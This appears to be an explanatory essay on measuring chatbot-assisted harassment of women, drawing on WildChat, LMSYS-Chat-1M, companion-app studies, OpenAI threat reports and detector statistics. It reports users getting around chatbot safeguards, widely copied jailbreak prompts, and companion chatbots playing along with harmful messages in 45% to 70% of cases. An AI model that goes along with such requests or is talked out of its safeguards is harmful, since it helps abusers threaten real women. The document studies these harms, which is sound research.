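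The survey also suggests that few cases reach the courts. A quarter of the women had reported online violence to the police, and only 10% of those, or about one in 40 of all the women surveyed, said that charges followed. More than a quarter of those who reported it met reluctance or a refusal to investigate.

### A million conversations with ChatGPT's models

WildChat, from which Mu and colleagues took some of their test prompts, is one of the largest public collections of chatbot conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations, and collected about a million.

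OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages and 5.18% of the chatbots' replies. Most of the flags on users' messages were for sexual content. The rates were 0.70% for harassment and 0.79% for violence in a breakdown that does not separate users from chatbots.

A second classifier, Detoxify, labeled 0.46% of WildChat as threatening. But it also labeled 0.18% of Dolly that way, a set of instructions and answers written by experts in which OpenAI's tool found no harassment. Zhao and colleagues set Detoxify to flag text at a score of only 0.1 out of 1. Much of the 0.46% may therefore be harmless.

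A threat in WildChat is quite likely to be part of a story. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to sort the dataset's 573,453 English conversations and found that 34% involved requests for fiction. The share was 71% among conversations that an automatic filter had labelled toxic.

A few people also wrote a large share of the collection. 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the total to 7.1%. The same correction could change the rates for harassment and threats just as much.

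*Understanding the Use and Implications of Large Language Models on Gender-Based Discrimination*, by Moe at Rutgers University, is a close reading of 120 WildChat conversations for attitudes to women. Many contained stereotypes, sexual objectification or physical violence, and users got around the chatbot's safeguards in 63 of the 120 (52.5%). This is useful evidence of what such conversations contain, but not of the rate for chatbots in general, because researchers studying harmful attitudes have good reason to choose conversations where they expect to find them. Even if the 120 were a random sample of some larger group, the share in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 61%.

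### How the audience changes the rate

The other large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied its 777,453 English conversations from 2023, which involved 25 models. They focused mainly on people who abuse chatbots, but had to separate them from users who wanted a chatbot to write something abusive.

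OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged 1.10% of users' messages for harassment or hate. Zeng and colleagues also used a list of word patterns to search for hostility towards the chatbot. They then had a language model check 223 messages that the moderation tool had flagged but the patterns had missed. Only 8.1% of these were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked it for toxic text, such as racist jokes. Nearly 1% of messages in this collection may therefore have been requests for harassing or hateful material, though some were erotic fiction or role-play. Zeng and colleagues give no separate rate for threats because they combined them with other harassment and hate.

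The flags also miss many harmful messages. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), the paper that introduced the collection, gives examples of sexual and violent requests that the moderation tool let through, including a plain request for a story about rape. Zeng and colleagues had a person read 29 messages that neither of their detectors had flagged, and 4 were hostile or harmful. The sample is tiny, but even the low end of the resulting estimate, 5.5%, would mean the detectors missed about as many such messages as they caught.

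The comparison between models illustrates selection bias. The share of conversations in which the user's messages were flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. The widest differences were in users' first messages, before the model had written anything. Models with weaker safeguards seem to have attracted people who already wanted abusive text.

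The same problem affects comparisons between collections. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues think its anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid under their own names. People who share a conversation publicly have a reason to leave such things out.

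Companion apps are harder to study because their conversations are private. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) uses dialogues that users posted online. The chatbots became more sexual or more hostile as their users did, and played along with harmful messages in 45% to 70% of cases. This supports the idea that much of the abuse on these apps mirrors the user. But people tend to post their strangest conversations. The researchers also collected dialogues in which the chatbot's own messages had high moderation scores, so the sample was bound to include many chatbots that had joined in.

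### What companies publish

OpenAI has far more conversations than any of these researchers, and it has published reports on misuse since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some that ran scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). This count covers only networks, so it is almost no help in estimating how many individuals OpenAI has banned for acts such as threatening a former wife from a single account.

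Some individual cases are closer to harassment. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user whose tactics matched online activity against dissidents and critics around the world. The company's account of that report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of a campaign. If they do, no single company can see the whole campaign.

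Ban counts would be hard to interpret even if companies broke them down by offence. A company that doubled its team of investigators might ban twice as many harassers even if the amount of harassment had not changed. OpenAI also chooses which cases to describe, and it has good reason to pick those that other companies can learn from or that show its own systems working.

OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol breaks the company's harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 outputs is more useful because it starts from ordinary conversations. WildChat's harassment rate of 0.70% is about 80 times higher. Newer models probably account for part of the gap, but WildChat's figure also counts any text that a filter flags, including fiction that OpenAI might allow.

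Gupta and colleagues are sceptical of what companies disclose. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content in recent reports on how people use their chatbots, despite plenty of evidence that people ask for it. The companies may have counted it under a general heading such as content creation. They could do the same with requests for threats, and outsiders could not tell.

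### Twelve studies out of 2,345

McGlynn and colleagues found 12 relevant academic studies among 2,345, but only five of the 12 were peer-reviewed. They also found four relevant reports by organizations such as UNESCO.

McGlynn and colleagues blame the shortage on what they call "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers lack the concepts to recognize this abuse as a harm. As evidence, they point out that six of the 12 studies described conduct that amounted to violence against women without calling it that. In one of the six, researchers asked chatbots how to harass a particular person online but never mentioned gender. Only one of the 12, by Sarah Wyer and Sue Black, explicitly framed its subject as violence against women. Wyer and Black had GPT-3 models complete openings such as "Women can" and "Men can", and sexualized violence was the top topic in the completions about women.

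The explanation is plausible, but the ratio of 12 to 2,345 is weak evidence for it. The search combined words like "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" with broad words like "harm" and "dependence", so it was bound to return thousands of irrelevant papers. Many were about bias in general, mental health or people who abuse chatbots. A narrower search might have returned only 200 papers, including the same 12.

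The search could also have missed relevant work because its published terms do not include "language model", "toxic" or "threat", which computer scientists tend to use. They usually classify harmful text by its content rather than by whom it hurts, so a paper on toxicity can be relevant to rape threats without mentioning women.

Limited access also contributes to the shortage. Companies hold most of the conversations, and interviewing victims safely takes time and money. For this reason, McGlynn and colleagues relied on support organizations instead of interviewing victims themselves.

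### Who wrote this message?

Collecting threats that people have received and running them through a detector of AI-written text is a poor alternative to surveys and chat logs when the messages are short. Such a detector relies on small statistical differences between human and AI writing, and a short message contains too few words for those differences to add up.

Suppose a detector gives each word a score and averages them. Suppose also that the words in AI-written messages score 0.1 standard deviations higher, on average, than those in human ones, and that the words vary independently. The gap between the two kinds of message, measured against the chance variation in a message's average score, is then

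gap = 0.1 × √n

where n is the number of words. If the researcher accepts false alarms on 1% of human messages, the detector catches the following shares of AI-written ones:

| Length of message | Gap | AI-written messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.45 | 3% |
| 100 words | 1.0 | 9% |
| 500 words | 2.2 | 46% |
| 2,000 words | 4.5 | 98% |

Real detectors may do better or worse than this invented one, but length affects them in the same way. Many threats are closer to 20 words than to 2,000. If 100 of 1,000 such threats came from a chatbot, the invented detector would catch three of those 100 and wrongly flag nine of the 900 written by people.

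A researcher who knew both error rates exactly could still work backwards from the 12 flags to the right total, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would change the estimate a lot. If the researcher assumed a rate of 1% when it was really 1.2%, they would estimate that 19% of the threats were AI-written when the true share was 10%.

There is also no clear line between messages written by people and messages written by chatbots. A man may write a threat himself and have a chatbot correct the grammar, or ask for a letter and rewrite half of it. The best way to determine who wrote a message is to compare it with the sender's chat logs, as detectives did in the case of Darren Zhou. But that requires a suspect and a company's cooperation, so it cannot produce a national estimate.

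### Does AI add to the harm?

Some argue that AI makes harassment worse by letting one person send more messages, make each one different and fill them with personal detail. Posetti and colleagues write that generative AI made it much easier and cheaper to produce believable abuse, though their example is deepfakes. Sceptics reply that threats such as "I know where you live" have always been easy to write. Billy Counterman, for example, sent hundreds of messages to a singer without help from a chatbot.

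The sceptics have a good case on the number of messages. Suppose a man needs 40 seconds to write a threat and 20 seconds to find an account and send it, so he can send 60 an hour. If a chatbot cuts the writing to five seconds, he can send 144. But if he pastes the same threat every time, he can send 180 without a chatbot.

The survey results partly fit this view. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, 73% of women journalists had experienced online violence in their work. In 2025 the figure was 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the question was whether a woman had ever experienced online violence, so the figure would hardly change if the same women now received ten times as many messages.

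AI could make a bigger difference by automating the sending of messages. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically to several social media platforms and manage interactions on them. A harasser could use the same kind of code, though these accounts were not sending threats. However, OpenAI judged in October 2025 that, overall, malicious users were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster and were not gaining new abilities.

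Variety matters mainly because a platform can easily block identical copies of a message. A chatbot can reword a threat a hundred times, which would defeat such a filter, but harassers may not bother to do this. Zhao and colleagues found that users had copied seven jailbreak prompts from the internet a total of nearly 10,000 times, so even people using a chatbot often copy and paste. To find out, social media companies could check whether the threats they remove have become less alike since 2022.

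The strongest part of the case against AI is that it can make abuse personal. In seconds, a chatbot can read a woman's posts, work out what she fears losing and write something that uses it. Most people who send a crude insult would never make that effort themselves. McGlynn and colleagues argue that such specific help also moves a user more quickly from curiosity to abuse. The best evidence so far comes from individual cases, such as that of Jane Doe, who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports. Public collections of chat logs are of little use here because their organizers try to remove names and addresses before release.

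Survey researchers could do better by asking women what the messages contained, such as a home address, a child's school or an imitation of a friend's writing, and how the messages affected them. Recipients can answer these questions without knowing who or what wrote them. Posetti and colleagues plan to look more closely at the different forms of AI-assisted abuse in a fuller report.
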